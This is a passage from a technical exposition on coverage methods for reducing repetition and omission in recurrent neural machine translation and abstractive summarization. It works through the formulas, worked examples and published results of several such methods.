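With a fertility of 1, the first word appears over-translated. With a fertility of 1.5, its entry is 1.5/1.5 = 1.0, so it has received exactly the expected amount of attention. The other two words are mostly untranslated in both cases.

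### A learned record

In the second version, a small recurrent network updates the record:

$$C_{i,j} = f\big(C_{i-1,j},\; \alpha_{i,j},\; h_j,\; s_{i-1}\big)$$

The record can now have several numbers per source word, and the network learns what to store in them. It has no separate fertility term, since $h_j$ already carries information about the word. The simplest choice of $f$ is a single tanh layer. The better choice in the experiments was a gated recurrent unit. If $u_{i,j}$ stands for the three inputs $\alpha_{i,j}$, $h_j$ and $s_{i-1}$ joined into one vector, the usual form of this unit is

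$$z = \sigma(W_z u_{i,j} + U_z C_{i-1,j}), \qquad r = \sigma(W_r u_{i,j} + U_r C_{i-1,j})$$

$$\tilde{C} = \tanh\big(W u_{i,j} + U (r \circ C_{i-1,j})\big), \qquad C_{i,j} = (1 - z) \circ C_{i-1,j} + z \circ \tilde{C}$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The unit first computes a candidate record $\tilde{C}$, and the gate $r$ controls how much of the old record goes into it. The gate $z$ then controls how much of the old record the candidate replaces. For example, when a source word receives almost no attention, the unit can learn to keep $z$ near zero and leave that word's record almost unchanged.

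The gated version is more flexible but harder to interpret. An entry of 0.4 in the linguistic version means that the word has received 40% of its expected attention, whereas in the gated version its meaning depends on what the network has learned.

### How coverage changes the attention

Both versions affect the translation through the attention score. The original score compares the decoder's state with each source vector, and Tu and colleagues add a third term:

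$$e_{i,j} = v_a^{\top}\tanh\big(W_a s_{i-1} + U_a h_j + V_a C_{i-1,j}\big)$$

The weights $V_a$ are learned, like $v_a$, $W_a$ and $U_a$. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights as before.

Continuing the example, suppose the scores for the third output word are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 without coverage. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the decoder would return to the first word. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the trained network subtracts 2 from a score for each unit of coverage. With the coverage vector (1.0, 0.3, 0.2), the scores become 0, 0.4 and 0.1, and the weights become 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31. The second word now receives the most attention. Because the weights always sum to one, lowering the weight of a finished word raises the weights of the others, so coverage discourages both repetition and omission.

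Fertility also matters. If the first word's coverage were 1.5 instead of 1.0, its weight would fall to 0.12, which would be a mistake if the word still had an output word to produce.

Training adjusts $V_a$ only to make the reference translations more probable, so the network could learn to ignore coverage. Tu and colleagues found that it learned the intended pattern, giving lower attention weights to source words that already had higher linguistic coverage. In one example sentence, the first four Chinese words received less attention once the decoder had written "romania reinforces old buildings".

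Coverage still gives a much weaker guarantee than the old bit string, and this matters most in a long loop. The attention weights at each step sum to one, so the total attention equals the number of output words. If a decoder writes 60 words for a three-word source, each source word receives an average of 20 units. Human translations contain nothing like this, so the network has had no training with such values. The tanh function also levels off, so when every source word has a very large coverage value, the coverage term dominates and the scores become nearly equal. Coverage then no longer helps the decoder choose which source word to attend to next. The gated version has a similar limit, since its entries stay between -1 and 1.

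Coverage also changes only which source words the decoder attends to, so it may do little to prevent repetition once the decoder relies mainly on its own output.

Other groups proposed similar records in the same year. Cohn and colleagues also fed summed attention into the score. The model in *Coverage Embedding Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) starts with a full record for each source word and updates it as it translates.

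### Results on Chinese-English translation

Tu and colleagues trained their systems on 1.25 million Chinese-English sentence pairs and tested them on three standard test sets. They compared them with Moses, a phrase-based system, and with GroundHog, an implementation of Bahdanau and colleagues' design. They also measured how well the attention matched human word alignments on 900 sentence pairs, using the alignment error rate:

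$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

$A$ is the set of word links taken from the model's attention, $S$ contains the links that human annotators were sure of, and $P$ also includes links they considered possible. A perfect alignment scores zero.

| System | Added parameters | Average BLEU | Alignment error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses | – | 28.41 | – |
| GroundHog | – | 28.32 | 54.67 |
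| + summed attention, no fertility | 1,000 | 29.42 | 53.55 |
| + summed attention with fertility | 3,000 | 29.86 | 52.13 |
| + learned record, no gates, one number per word | 4,000 | 29.12 | 54.46 |
| + learned record, gated, one number per word | 10,000 | 29.59 | 53.51 |
| + learned record, gated, ten numbers per word | 100,000 | 30.14 | 50.50 |

The plain sum of past attention raised BLEU by 1.1 points, about 60% of the best system's gain. The largest coverage model added only about 0.1% to GroundHog's 84.3 million parameters. Training slowed from 960 target words per second to 870 with summed attention and fertility, and to 800 with the largest gated coverage vector.

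The alignment results only partly support the idea that coverage works by directing attention to the right words. The system with the highest BLEU score also had the best alignment, but the system with the ungated record gained 0.8 BLEU points with almost no change in alignment error, so part of the benefit may come from something else. Even the best alignment error rate, 50.50%, is high. Coverage adds up the attention weights that produce these alignments, so its record of what the decoder has translated is also inaccurate.

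BLEU doesn't count repetitions or omissions, so the human evaluation is more informative. Two evaluators judged translations of 200 randomly chosen test sentences without knowing which system had produced them. They compared GroundHog with the ten-number gated version:

| | GroundHog | With coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Over-translated source words | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Under-translated source words | 25.0% | 16.7% |
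| Adequacy (faithfulness to the source) | 3.06 | 3.28 |
| Fluency | 3.54 | 3.73 |

Over-translation fell by 40% and under-translation by 33%. Under-translation affected more than five times as many source words, so most of the absolute improvement came from reducing it. Some repetition remained, with one source word in 37 still over-translated, down from one in 22.

These figures are a poor measure of loops. They give the share of source words that a system translated too often, which is the same whether it translated a word twice or twenty times. Tu and colleagues did not separately report how many outputs got stuck in a loop.

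GroundHog omitted the most in long sentences with several clauses, sometimes skipping a whole clause. Its translations of sentences over about 40 words were much too short, and coverage made them longer. In one test sentence, Jordan averaged 24.3 points this season and had surgery three weeks ago, and his team has won four games and lost eight since then. GroundHog left out the team's record and merged the other two clauses into nonsense about "an average score of eight weeks ahead". The system with coverage translated all three clauses, but badly. It replaced the 24.3 with a marker for an unknown word, and although coverage had directed the decoder to the team's record, the decoder translated it as "a team in the period of 4 to 8".

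### A later test with a repetition score

Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins (2018), in *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the coverage vector as a baseline for their own method and measured repetition directly. They chose small training sets, where omissions and repetitions are most common. Their recurrent system scored attention differently from GroundHog, so they adapted the coverage term:

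$$z_{t,j} = s_{t-1}^{\top}\big(W h_j + v\,\beta_{t-1,j}\big)$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is the attention score and $\beta_{t-1,j}$ is the total attention that source word $j$ has received so far, without fertility. This score has no tanh, so the effect of coverage doesn't level off as the total grows.

Their repetition score compares each translation with a human reference. Let $t(s)$ be the number of times that a bigram $s$ occurs in the translation and $r(s)$ the number of times that it occurs in the reference. The score for a sentence is

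$$\sum_{s:\,t(s)\ge 2}\max\{0,\; t(s)-r(s)\} \;+\; 2\sum_{w}\max\{0,\; t(ww)-r(ww)\}$$

where $ww$ is a word written twice in a row. If the reference contains "old buildings" once and the translation contains it three times, the first sum grows by 2. Malaviya and colleagues add up the sentence scores and express the total per 100 reference words. They also estimate the percentage of source words that the translation dropped. The table gives both results without and with the coverage vector:

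| Language pair | Training sentence pairs | Repetition score | Dropped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-English | 153,326 | 3.37 → 2.93 | 5.89 → 5.65 |
| Japanese-English | 329,882 | 13.48 → 11.07 | 23.30 → 22.18 |
| Romanian-English | 560,767 | 2.45 → 2.42 | 5.59 → 5.47 |

Repetition fell by 18% for Japanese, 13% for German and only 1% for Romanian. These reductions are much smaller than the 40% in Tu and colleagues' human evaluation, but the two measures are hard to compare. The automatic score also counts harmless repetition, such as repeating a word where the reference uses a synonym, which coverage would not be expected to remove. The coverage model here also lacked the fertility term and the learned record, though the plain sum had provided most of the BLEU gain in the Chinese-English experiment.

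The benefit also depended on the rest of the system. Malaviya and colleagues repeated the test with sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give source words a weight of exactly zero. With sparsemax, adding the coverage vector lowered BLEU by 0.5 points for German and 0.7 for Romanian, and increased the share of dropped words in both.

### Why Tu and colleagues did not train fertility directly

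In the linguistic version, nothing forces $\Phi_j$ to match the number of words that a source word actually produces. The network learns whatever value helps it predict the reference translations. An obvious improvement is to add a penalty to the training objective whenever the total attention on a word differs from its predicted fertility. For each sentence pair, the model would then maximize

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\Phi_j - \sum_{i=1}^{I}\alpha_{i,j}\Big)^2$$

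where $I$ is the length of the translation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the three-word example ended after two output words, the first word would incur no penalty, because its total attention of 1.5 equals its fertility. If the other two words had a fertility of 1, they would incur penalties of $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for receiving too little attention.

Tu and colleagues tried this and found that it consistently made translations worse, while slightly improving the alignments. They argue that the total attention on a position doesn't measure how much of that word the decoder has translated. The encoder reads the whole sentence, so the vector at position $j$ also contains information about neighbouring words. A decoder may attend to that position for this information without translating word $j$, as it does when it attends to "man" in order to write *l'*. Forcing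 the total to match a word count therefore discourages useful attention.

Later evidence supports this view. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, reviews several studies in which attention differed considerably from traditional word alignments. In one, the two mostly agreed for nouns, but for verbs attention also captured other information. This objection also applies to the coverage vector, which adds up the same attention weights. However, the vector is only an extra input, so the network can learn to give it little influence when it is misleading, whereas a training penalty applies regardless.

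Cohn and colleagues had a more mixed experience. They first considered a penalty from image captioning that pushes the total attention on every source position towards 1. They judged it too restrictive for translation, where some words, such as articles, often disappear and others need several output words. Instead, they let the network predict a normal distribution for each word's total attention, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and added the log probability of the actual total $f_j$ to the training objective. Apart from a constant, this term is

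$$-\frac{(f_j - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} - \log \sigma_j$$

This is still a squared penalty, but its strength varies from word to word. When a word's fertility is hard to predict, the network can output a large variance, which reduces the penalty.

They tested the objective on a Chinese-English corpus of only 44,016 sentence pairs and measured perplexity, where lower is better. The model without the fertility objective scored 4.56. Adding the objective from the start of training raised perplexity to 5.20, but adding it to an already trained model lowered perplexity to 4.31. They suggest that the objective limits exploration early in training, when the network has not yet learned where to attend, while a trained model can provide reliable estimates of fertility.

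The timing of the penalty may therefore explain part of the harm that Tu and colleagues observed, although the corpora, penalties and quality measures all differed. Summarization researchers later used a narrower penalty, the coverage loss, which applies only when a model attends to the same positions again.

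## Other ways recurrent translators tracked the source

Tu and colleagues kept a separate record of past attention and added it to the attention score. Between 2016 and 2018, other groups put this history elsewhere, such as in learned word vectors, the attention formula or the source representation. Google used the history only to score candidate translations. Nearly all of these systems improved BLEU scores, but only some of the researchers counted repetitions, and they used different measures.

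### Coverage embeddings

Tu and colleagues' summed record starts at zero and grows. *Coverage Embedding Models for Neural Machine Translation*, from a group at IBM, does the reverse. Each word in the source vocabulary has a learned vector of 100 numbers, called a coverage embedding, which the model shrinks toward zero as the decoder translates the word.

The simpler of the two update rules subtracts something after every output word:

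$$c_{i,j} = c_{i-1,j} - \alpha_{i,j}\, W y_i$$

Here $c_{i,j}$ is the record for source word $j$ after output word $i$, $y_i$ is the vector of the word the decoder just wrote, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The amount subtracted depends on how much attention the source word received and which word the decoder wrote. The second rule uses a gated recurrent unit with the same two inputs. In both cases, the record enters the attention score at the next step, as in Tu and colleagues' model.

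The starting vectors can also encode fertility. If each source word's record were a single number, and each output word subtracted 1 from the record of the word it translates, a source word that usually produces two output words could start at 2. An article that is usually dropped in translation could start at 0. A word's starting value is the same in every sentence, whereas Tu and colleagues predict fertility from the context.

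The group trained on 5 million Chinese-English sentence pairs and counted repeated phrases of at least four words in its translations of 1,664 test sentences:

| System | BLEU | Repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.53 | 209 |
| + gated update | 35.59 | 79 |
| + gated update and subtraction | 36.60 | 50 |
| + training penalty for records not empty at the end | 36.80 | 47 |

With 11 million training pairs, the baseline produced 115 repeated phrases and the gated version produced 16. More data helped, but coverage removed most of the remaining repetition. Counting repeated phrases gives better evidence about loops than counting over-translated words, because a repeated four-word phrase is rarely harmless. It still doesn't show whether coverage can stop a loop that has already started, since the researchers did not report how many times each phrase occurred.

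Coverage improved the attention itself only slightly. The best coverage model raised the attention's F1 score against human word alignments from 44.2 to 46.5, while a dedicated alignment program trained on human alignments reached 76.0. F1 combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of correct links that are found.

### Temporal attention

The same IBM group also tried a method with no new parameters. Sankaran, Mi and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Attention Model for Neural Machine Translation*, store the exponentials of all past attention scores for each source word and divide the current one by their sum:

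$$b_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(e_{i,j})}{\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}\exp(e_{k,j})}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{b_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{J} b_{i,l}}$$

The first step has no history, so it uses ordinary attention.

Suppose the exponentiated attention scores for three source words are 8, 1 and 1 at the first step and 6, 3 and 1 at the second. Ordinary attention would give the first word a weight of 0.6 at the second step. Temporal attention divides 6 by 8, 3 by 1 and 1 by 1, then normalizes the results to get weights of 0.16, 0.63 and 0.21, so the decoder attends most to the second word. A source word that needs several output words can keep the decoder's attention only if its score rises enough to offset the division.

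The division has less effect on a long loop. If the loop produces the same scores on every pass, each pass adds the same amounts to the stored sums, so the sums grow in proportion and the normalization cancels the growth. The weights in the tenth copy are therefore almost the same as in the fifth, and the division discourages later copies no more than earlier ones.

On the same Chinese-English test set, temporal attention raised BLEU from 34.53 to 36.34, about the same as the best coverage embeddings. On German-English, it raised BLEU from 24.91 to 26.66, while coverage embeddings reached 25.74. The researchers compared repetition counts only with those of local attention, in which the decoder attends to a small window of source words. Temporal attention produced 40% fewer repetitions, with an average length of 3.47 instead of 7.27.

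One German sentence describes a protest outside a McDonald's restaurant. The baseline wrote "the McDonald 's at McDonald 's at McDonald 's", while the system with temporal attention named the restaurant once. It also turned the cashiers demanding higher pay into "casks". In a Japanese example, the system no longer repeated a whole phrase, but its short translation contained the word for "especially" three times. Researchers later tried the method for summarization.

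### Changing the source representation

In the designs above, the encoder's vectors stay the same throughout the translation. Meng, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, let the decoder rewrite them after every output word. The rewriting has two steps:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j \circ (1 - \alpha_{i,j} F_i), \qquad h_j^{\text{new}} = \tilde{h}_j + \alpha_{i,j} U_i$$

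The network uses the decoder's state to compute the vectors $F_i$ and $U_i$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. $F_i$ controls what to erase, and $U_i$ supplies new content. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ determines how strongly the rewriting affects source word $j$.

If a source word has an attention weight of 0.9, an entry of 0.5 in its vector, and corresponding entries of 0.8 in $F_i$ and 0.1 in $U_i$, erasing reduces the vector entry to 0.14, and adding the new content raises it to 0.23. With an attention weight of 0.05, the entry would only fall from 0.5 to 0.485. The decoder computes its attention at the next step from the updated vectors, so it can learn to recognize which source words it has already used.

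The rewriting can also destroy source information. With these values, each visit leaves 28% of the original entry, so three visits leave about 2%, and the rest comes from the decoder's state. If the decoder kept returning to the same words, it would increasingly read information from its own past states instead of the source.

Meng and colleagues compared interactive attention with a strong baseline and with the same baseline plus Tu and colleagues' gated coverage model. Average BLEU over four Chinese-English test sets was 34.38 for the baseline, 35.40 with coverage and 36.44 with interactive attention. They did not count repetitions, and their example translations mainly illustrate omissions.

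Two later designs reduced repetition without storing how much attention each source word had received. Zhang, Xiong and Su (2017), in *A GRU-Gated Attention Model for Neural Machine Translation*, observed that the weighted averages of source vectors that the decoder uses to predict words barely changed from one step to the next. A decoder that receives almost the same input at every step may well repeat a word. Their model therefore combines every source vector with the decoder's current state before computing attention, and discards the result after the step. This made the averages vary about five times as much between steps. The repeated 4-gram rate fell from 2.97% to 1.94% in the better of their two versions, compared with 1.29% in human translations. The alignment error rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6%, compared with 50.5% for Tu and colleagues' best model.

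Lin, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding-History-Based Adaptive Control of Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, use a single memory vector for the whole translation. The network updates it after each step from the decoder's state and the weighted average of the source vectors. A gate computed from this memory then multiplies every entry of that average by a number between 0 and 1 before the network predicts the next word. This almost halved the share of duplicated 4-grams on one Chinese-English test set and raised average BLEU over six sets from 33.10 to 36.71.

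This result complicates the case for stronger source grounding. Repetition fell even though the gate can only reduce the source information at a given step. Some repetition may therefore come from the decoder receiving source information it has already used, rather than from a lack of source information.

### Fertility and word order

Phrase-based systems also had a distortion model, which scored how far the decoder jumped in the source between one phrase and the next. Cohn and colleagues added similar information to the attention score. They used the positions of the source and output words, the previous step's attention to a source word and its neighbours, and the total past attention to those words. On a small Chinese-English corpus, these features lowered perplexity from 4.77 to 4.56.

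They measured BLEU by using their models to re-rank 100 candidate translations of each sentence from a phrase-based system. Their models scored higher than an ordinary attention model used the same way, by 0.05 points for Romanian, 0.5 for Estonian and 3.0 for Chinese, where they combined several models. Since phrase-based systems can't loop, this test could not show whether the features prevent loops.

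Feng and colleagues tried three designs on half a million Chinese-English sentence pairs. The first passes the previous step's weighted average of source vectors to the attention score, which gives the decoder some information about what it has just read. This raised BLEU from 31.02 to 33.14, but long repetitions survived in some sentences because the memory covers only one step. The second gives the attention mechanism its own recurrent state. It removed a long repetition in one example but scored 30.02, below the baseline. The third, which scored 32.21, starts with a summary of the source sentence that a gate shrinks as the decoder uses it up. Feng and colleagues showed the effect on repetition only through examples.

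Malaviya and colleagues came closest to the strict record of phrase-based systems by giving each source word a fixed attention budget. If word $j$ has budget $f_j$, its weight at step $i$ must satisfy

$$\alpha_{i,j} \le f_j - \sum_{k=1}^{i-1}\alpha_{k,j}$$

A word that has used up its budget receives no more attention. If the softmax would give three words weights of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, but the first has only 0.2 of its budget left, one version of the method caps the first weight at 0.2 and scales up the others in proportion, to 0.50 and 0.30.

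The budgets do not guarantee that decoding ends, because a decoder can keep producing words by attending to an artificial source token with an unlimited budget. The researchers added this token because limiting a translation's length to the sum of the budgets caused problems in training. The researchers also added 1 to each word's predicted fertility, because the program that supplied the training values sometimes missed links. A word with a predicted fertility of 1 can therefore receive enough attention for two translations.

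The best version, which also lets weights be exactly zero, lowered the repetition score by 21% for German, 15% for Japanese and 19% for Romanian. The coverage vector lowered it by 13%, 18% and 1%, respectively. Part of the gain came from allowing zero weights, which reduced repetition by 3% to 11% even without budgets.

### The coverage penalty

Google's 2016 production system leaves the attention mechanism alone and uses past attention only to choose between candidate translations in beam search. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, score a candidate $y$ of length $I$ as

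$$s(y, x) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{lp}(y)} + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\!\Big(\min\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{I}\alpha_{i,j},\; 1\Big)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{lp}(y) = \frac{(5+I)^{a}}{(5+1)^{a}}$$

Every additional word lowers the log probability, so plain beam search favours short translations. Dividing by $\mathrm{lp}(y)$, which grows with length, partly corrects for this. The second term, the coverage penalty, adds up the attention each source word has received, caps each total at 1, and takes the logarithm. Wu and colleagues usually set both $a$ and $\beta$ to 0.2.

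Suppose a decoder has written three words for a three-word source, and the source words have received total attention of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.1. The first two totals are above 1, so they count as 1 and contribute $\log 1 = 0$. The third contributes $\log 0.1 = -2.30$. The penalty is $0.2 \times (-2.30) = -0.46$. Without the length correction, this has the same effect as multiplying the candidate's probability by 0.63.

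Because of the cap at 1, the term penalizes omission but doesn't directly penalize repetition. If the first word's total were 15 instead of 1.5, the penalty would be the same. The term does penalize repetition indirectly when two candidates have the same length, because attention used to repeat a word is not available for the rest of the source. But a loop makes the output longer, so this equal-length condition doesn't hold.

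A loop can reduce the penalty. Because softmax weights are never zero, a neglected word's total grows while the decoder repeats itself. Suppose the decoder in the example writes 20 more words about the first source word, with weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 at each step. The totals become 19.5, 3.0 and 0.5, and the penalty shrinks from -0.46 to -0.14, although the decoder has still not translated the third word. The extra words lower the candidate's log probability only slightly, because each new copy in a loop is very probable.

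Malaviya and colleagues tested the penalty, together with length normalization, on their recurrent system:

| Language pair | Repetition score | Dropped words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German-English | 3.37 → 3.47 | 5.89 → 5.74 |
| Japanese-English | 13.48 → 14.12 | 23.30 → 22.79 |
| Romanian-English | 2.45 → 2.48 | 5.59 → 5.49 |

For all three pairs, the system dropped slightly fewer words and repeated itself slightly more, as one would expect from the formula. Length normalization also favours longer outputs, so it may explain part of the increase in repetition.

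Wu and colleagues did not count repetitions. On English-French development data, the coverage penalty and length normalization together raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4, and the penalty alone gave the same gain. After reinforcement learning, which rewards translations for matching the reference, the gain was only 0.2 points. They think this is because the training already teaches the model to attend to the whole source.

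In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Coverage-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues later drop the cap, replacing $\min(\cdot, 1)$ with $\max(\cdot, \beta)$, where $\beta$ is now a minimum value for each total. The minimum prevents extreme penalties for words that the decoder has not reached yet, which matters because the decoder uses the score at every step. Without the cap, however, doubling a word's total from 1 to 2 improves the score as much as going from 0.5 to 1, so the score also improves when the decoder returns to a word it has already translated.

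### Attention as an alignment

Coverage embeddings, temporal attention, interactive attention, attention budgets and the coverage penalty all depend on using a single attention distribution for each output word as an alignment. A weight of 0.9 on a source word is taken to mean that the decoder is mostly translating that word. The poor match between attention and human alignments shows that this is only roughly true, even in recurrent systems. Wu and colleagues warn, when discussing rare words, that alignments from attention are unstable in deep networks.

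Adding up attention weights is simpler in a recurrent translator, which has only one set, than in a transformer, which has many sets, none of them designated as the alignment.

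## Coverage loss in recurrent summarization

The recurrent summarizers of 2016 and 2017 used the same kind of network as the translation models, with one attention distribution for each output word. They also repeated text, often whole sentences. Tu and colleagues' coverage vector was an obvious remedy to try, but a summary should leave out most of its source, so researchers first had to redefine coverage.

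### Why a summary should not cover its source

In *Cutting-off Redundant Repeating Generations for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, Suzuki and Nagata (2017) describe translation as mostly lossless, because nearly every source word has a counterpart in the output and longer sentences have longer translations. Summarization, by contrast, is lossy compression. The system has to select the important ideas, and the length of the summary hardly depends on the length of the source.

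CNN/Daily Mail, the standard test collection of the period, pairs news articles averaging 781 tokens with summaries averaging 56. Attention sums to 1 for each summary token, so the total for a 56-token summary is 56 units, or about 0.07 per article token, which is too little for every article token to receive a total of 1.

Training a summarizer towards that target could also do harm by discouraging it from selecting content. Suppose that the article has 400 tokens and the summary 56 words, and that the training objective adds the squared difference between each token's total attention and 1. Attending fully to 56 well-chosen tokens, once each, gives a penalty of 344, which is 1 for each remaining token. Spreading attention evenly gives every token 0.14 and a lower penalty of $400 \times 0.86^2 \approx 296$. Google's coverage penalty for beam search has a similar flaw for summarization, because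 it lowers a candidate's score for every source word left unattended.

### Copying words from the article

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) started from a recurrent summarizer with the attention mechanism of Bahdanau and colleagues. The model got facts wrong and repeated itself. When it summarized an article about Muhammadu Buhari, Nigeria's newly elected president, it replaced his name with markers for unknown words. Buhari had promised to thwart criminals who added to the country's instability, but in the summary he planned to "destabilize nigeria's economy".

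To fix the factual errors, they let the network copy words. Their pointer-generator network computes two distributions at each step: the usual one over a fixed vocabulary, $P_{\text{vocab}}$, and the attention distribution over the article, with weight $a_i^t$ on position $i$ at step $t$. It mixes them with a number $p_{\text{gen}}$ between 0 and 1, which it calculates from the decoder's state, the decoder's latest input and the weighted average of the source vectors:

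$$A_t(w) = \sum_{i\,:\,w_i = w} a_i^t, \qquad P(w) = (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\, A_t(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

Here $A_t(w)$ is the total attention on all positions in the article where the word $w$ occurs. Suppose "buhari" is missing from the vocabulary but occurs twice in the article, with attention weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.3, the network generates "buhari" with probability $0.7 \times (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.49$.

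Copying also makes attention a much better record of what the decoder has used. In a translator, a high weight on a source word only suggests that the decoder is translating it. In the pointer-generator, when $p_{\text{gen}}$ is low, the weight on a word is nearly the probability of writing that word. By the end of training, when the decoder received the words of a human summary, $p_{\text{gen}}$ averaged 0.53. When the network wrote summaries by itself, $p_{\text{gen}}$ averaged only 0.17, so copying supplied 83% of the output probability.

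### A penalty for returning to the same place

For repetition, See and colleagues used the plain sum of past attention as their coverage vector, without fertility, and fed it into the attention score as Tu and colleagues had done. The new element is the coverage loss. If $c_i^t$ is the total attention that position $i$ received before step $t$, the loss measures how much the current attention overlaps with it:

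$$\text{covloss}_t = \sum_i \min(a_i^t,\, c_i^t)$$

Suppose that the article has three positions and that the decoder has written one word. The table compares two choices for the second word:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past attention | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | |
| Returning to position 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.0 = 0.8 |
| Moving to position 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.0 = 0.15 |

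A position that the decoder never attends to adds nothing to the coverage loss, so the loss doesn't penalize the summarizer for skipping most of the article. The loss can't exceed 1 at any step, because the attention weights at that step sum to 1.

The training objective for each word is $-\log P(w_t^*) + \lambda\, \text{covloss}_t$, where $w_t^*$ is the next word of the human summary. With $\lambda = 1$, a coverage loss of 0.8 raises the objective as much as cutting the probability of the correct word by a factor of 2.2. This discourages the network from attending to the same part of the source again, but it can still do so when that makes the correct word much more probable.

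The coverage loss applies only during training. When the network generates a summary, it has only the coverage vector and what it learned to do with that vector. During training, the decoder receives human summaries as input, and these rarely repeat a sentence. The loss therefore trains the attention to move to new parts of the source, but it does not train the network to recover once it starts repeating itself.

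### Separating copying from coverage

See and colleagues added copying first and coverage second, so their results separate the two effects. They tested on 11,490 articles and compared the systems with a simple baseline that takes an article's first three sentences as its summary:

| System | Training iterations | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | about 600,000 | 31.33 | 11.81 |
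| + copying | under 230,000 | 36.44 | 15.66 |
| + coverage vector and coverage loss | 3,000 more | 39.53 | 17.28 |
| First three sentences | – | 40.34 | 17.70 |

Copying raised ROUGE-1 by 5.1 points. The summaries now contained the right names and almost always the right facts, but repetition was still very common.

They then tried the coverage vector without the loss, hoping that the attention would learn by itself to avoid positions it had already attended to, but saw no discernible reduction in repetition. In translation, by contrast, Tu and colleagues' coverage vector reduced over-translation without any extra loss. One possible reason is that a translator has to translate the whole sentence, so knowing what it has already translated helps it predict the next word. A summarizer has dozens of unused sentences to choose from, and knowing which ones it has used does little to help it predict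 which one comes next. Ordinary training would then do little to make the network use the vector.

With the coverage loss added, 3,000 more training iterations (about two hours) reduced its average value from about 0.5 to 0.2. The model's summaries then contained about as many duplicated n-grams as human-written summaries, and ROUGE-1 rose by another 3.1 points.

Training with the coverage loss from the first iteration interfered with the main objective and made the final model worse. Cohn and colleagues had similarly found that their fertility objective helped a trained translation model but harmed an untrained one. Doubling the loss weight $\lambda$ to 2 reduced the coverage loss further, but made the network worse at predicting the human summaries.

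The ROUGE gain is weaker evidence than the drop in duplicated n-grams. In *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) measured what share of the released model's 25-word sequences also occurred in the article. The share was over 20% without coverage and 28.72% with it. Human summaries had almost no overlap with their articles, even for much shorter sequences. Copying tends to raise ROUGE scores on news, so part of the gain may come from heavier copying rather than from the removal of repeated sentences.

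Their results also suggest that heavier copying explains only a minority of the ROUGE-1 gain from coverage. They changed beam search to penalize outputs that copy too much, which cut the share of copied 25-word sequences in the coverage model from 28.72% to 3.93%. Coverage raised ROUGE-1 from 35.77 to 38.82 with ordinary beam search and from 34.10 to 36.22 with the modified search, so about two thirds of the gain remained.

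The experiment also provides little evidence about endless loops. See and colleagues limited summaries to 120 tokens, and beam search almost never reached the limit. Faulty summaries typically contained the same sentence two or three times and then ended normally.

### Accurate sentences, repeated

The pointer-generator without coverage is a useful test of source grounding because the text it repeated was faithful to the source. Its whole summary of an article about the football club Porto was one sentence repeated three times. The sentence, about a striker's puzzlement at a warm welcome from fans, was copied word for word from the article. Its summary of a politicians' visit to a nursery makes the same accurate statement about free childcare three times in a row. Its summary of attacks in Egypt twice names the group that claimed responsibility, also in wording from the article.

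The network without copying made a different kind of error on the same articles. It reported that Porto had won a match they lost 6-1, and it changed 600,000 children to 25. Adding copying removed these errors but not the repetition. In a talk about the work, See and colleagues therefore presented inaccuracy and repetition as separate problems with separate solutions.

Stronger source grounding is therefore not sufficient to prevent repetition. The words of the Porto summary depended on the source about as strongly as possible, and each repetition was as well supported by the article as the first occurrence. The decoder's history still affected the output, because the attention scores depend on the decoder's state. A plausible explanation is that the state at the end of the sentence resembled the state just before the sentence began, so the attention returned to the same starting point and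 the model copied the sentence again. Coverage acts on the choice of where to attend next.

This argument concerns repetition that draws on the source, so it does not apply to the pizza translation, whose repeated phrases had no basis in the German sentence. Stronger grounding might well help a translation model that has stopped using its source.

Coverage can also make a summary less coherent. With coverage, the Porto summary no longer repeated itself, but one sentence began with "however" and referred to a statement the summary had left out. See and colleagues note that each sentence was accurate but the summary did not make sense as a whole. Coverage steers the decoder away from source text it has already used, but it does not identify which of the remaining text is important.

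### Limiting how often a word may appear

Suzuki and Nagata put the limit on the output vocabulary instead of the source. They worked on headlines, where the output may have as little as 75 bytes of space and every repeated word displaces a useful one. Before decoding starts, their network reads the source and estimates two numbers for every word in the vocabulary. The first, $\hat{r}(w)$, is an upper limit on how often the word may appear. The second, $\hat{g}(w)$, lies between 0 and 1 and indicates whether the word should appear at all. At each step, the decoder adds an adjustment to the word's log probability:

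$$\log\big(\min(1, \max(0, \tilde{r}(w))) \cdot \hat{g}(w)\big)$$

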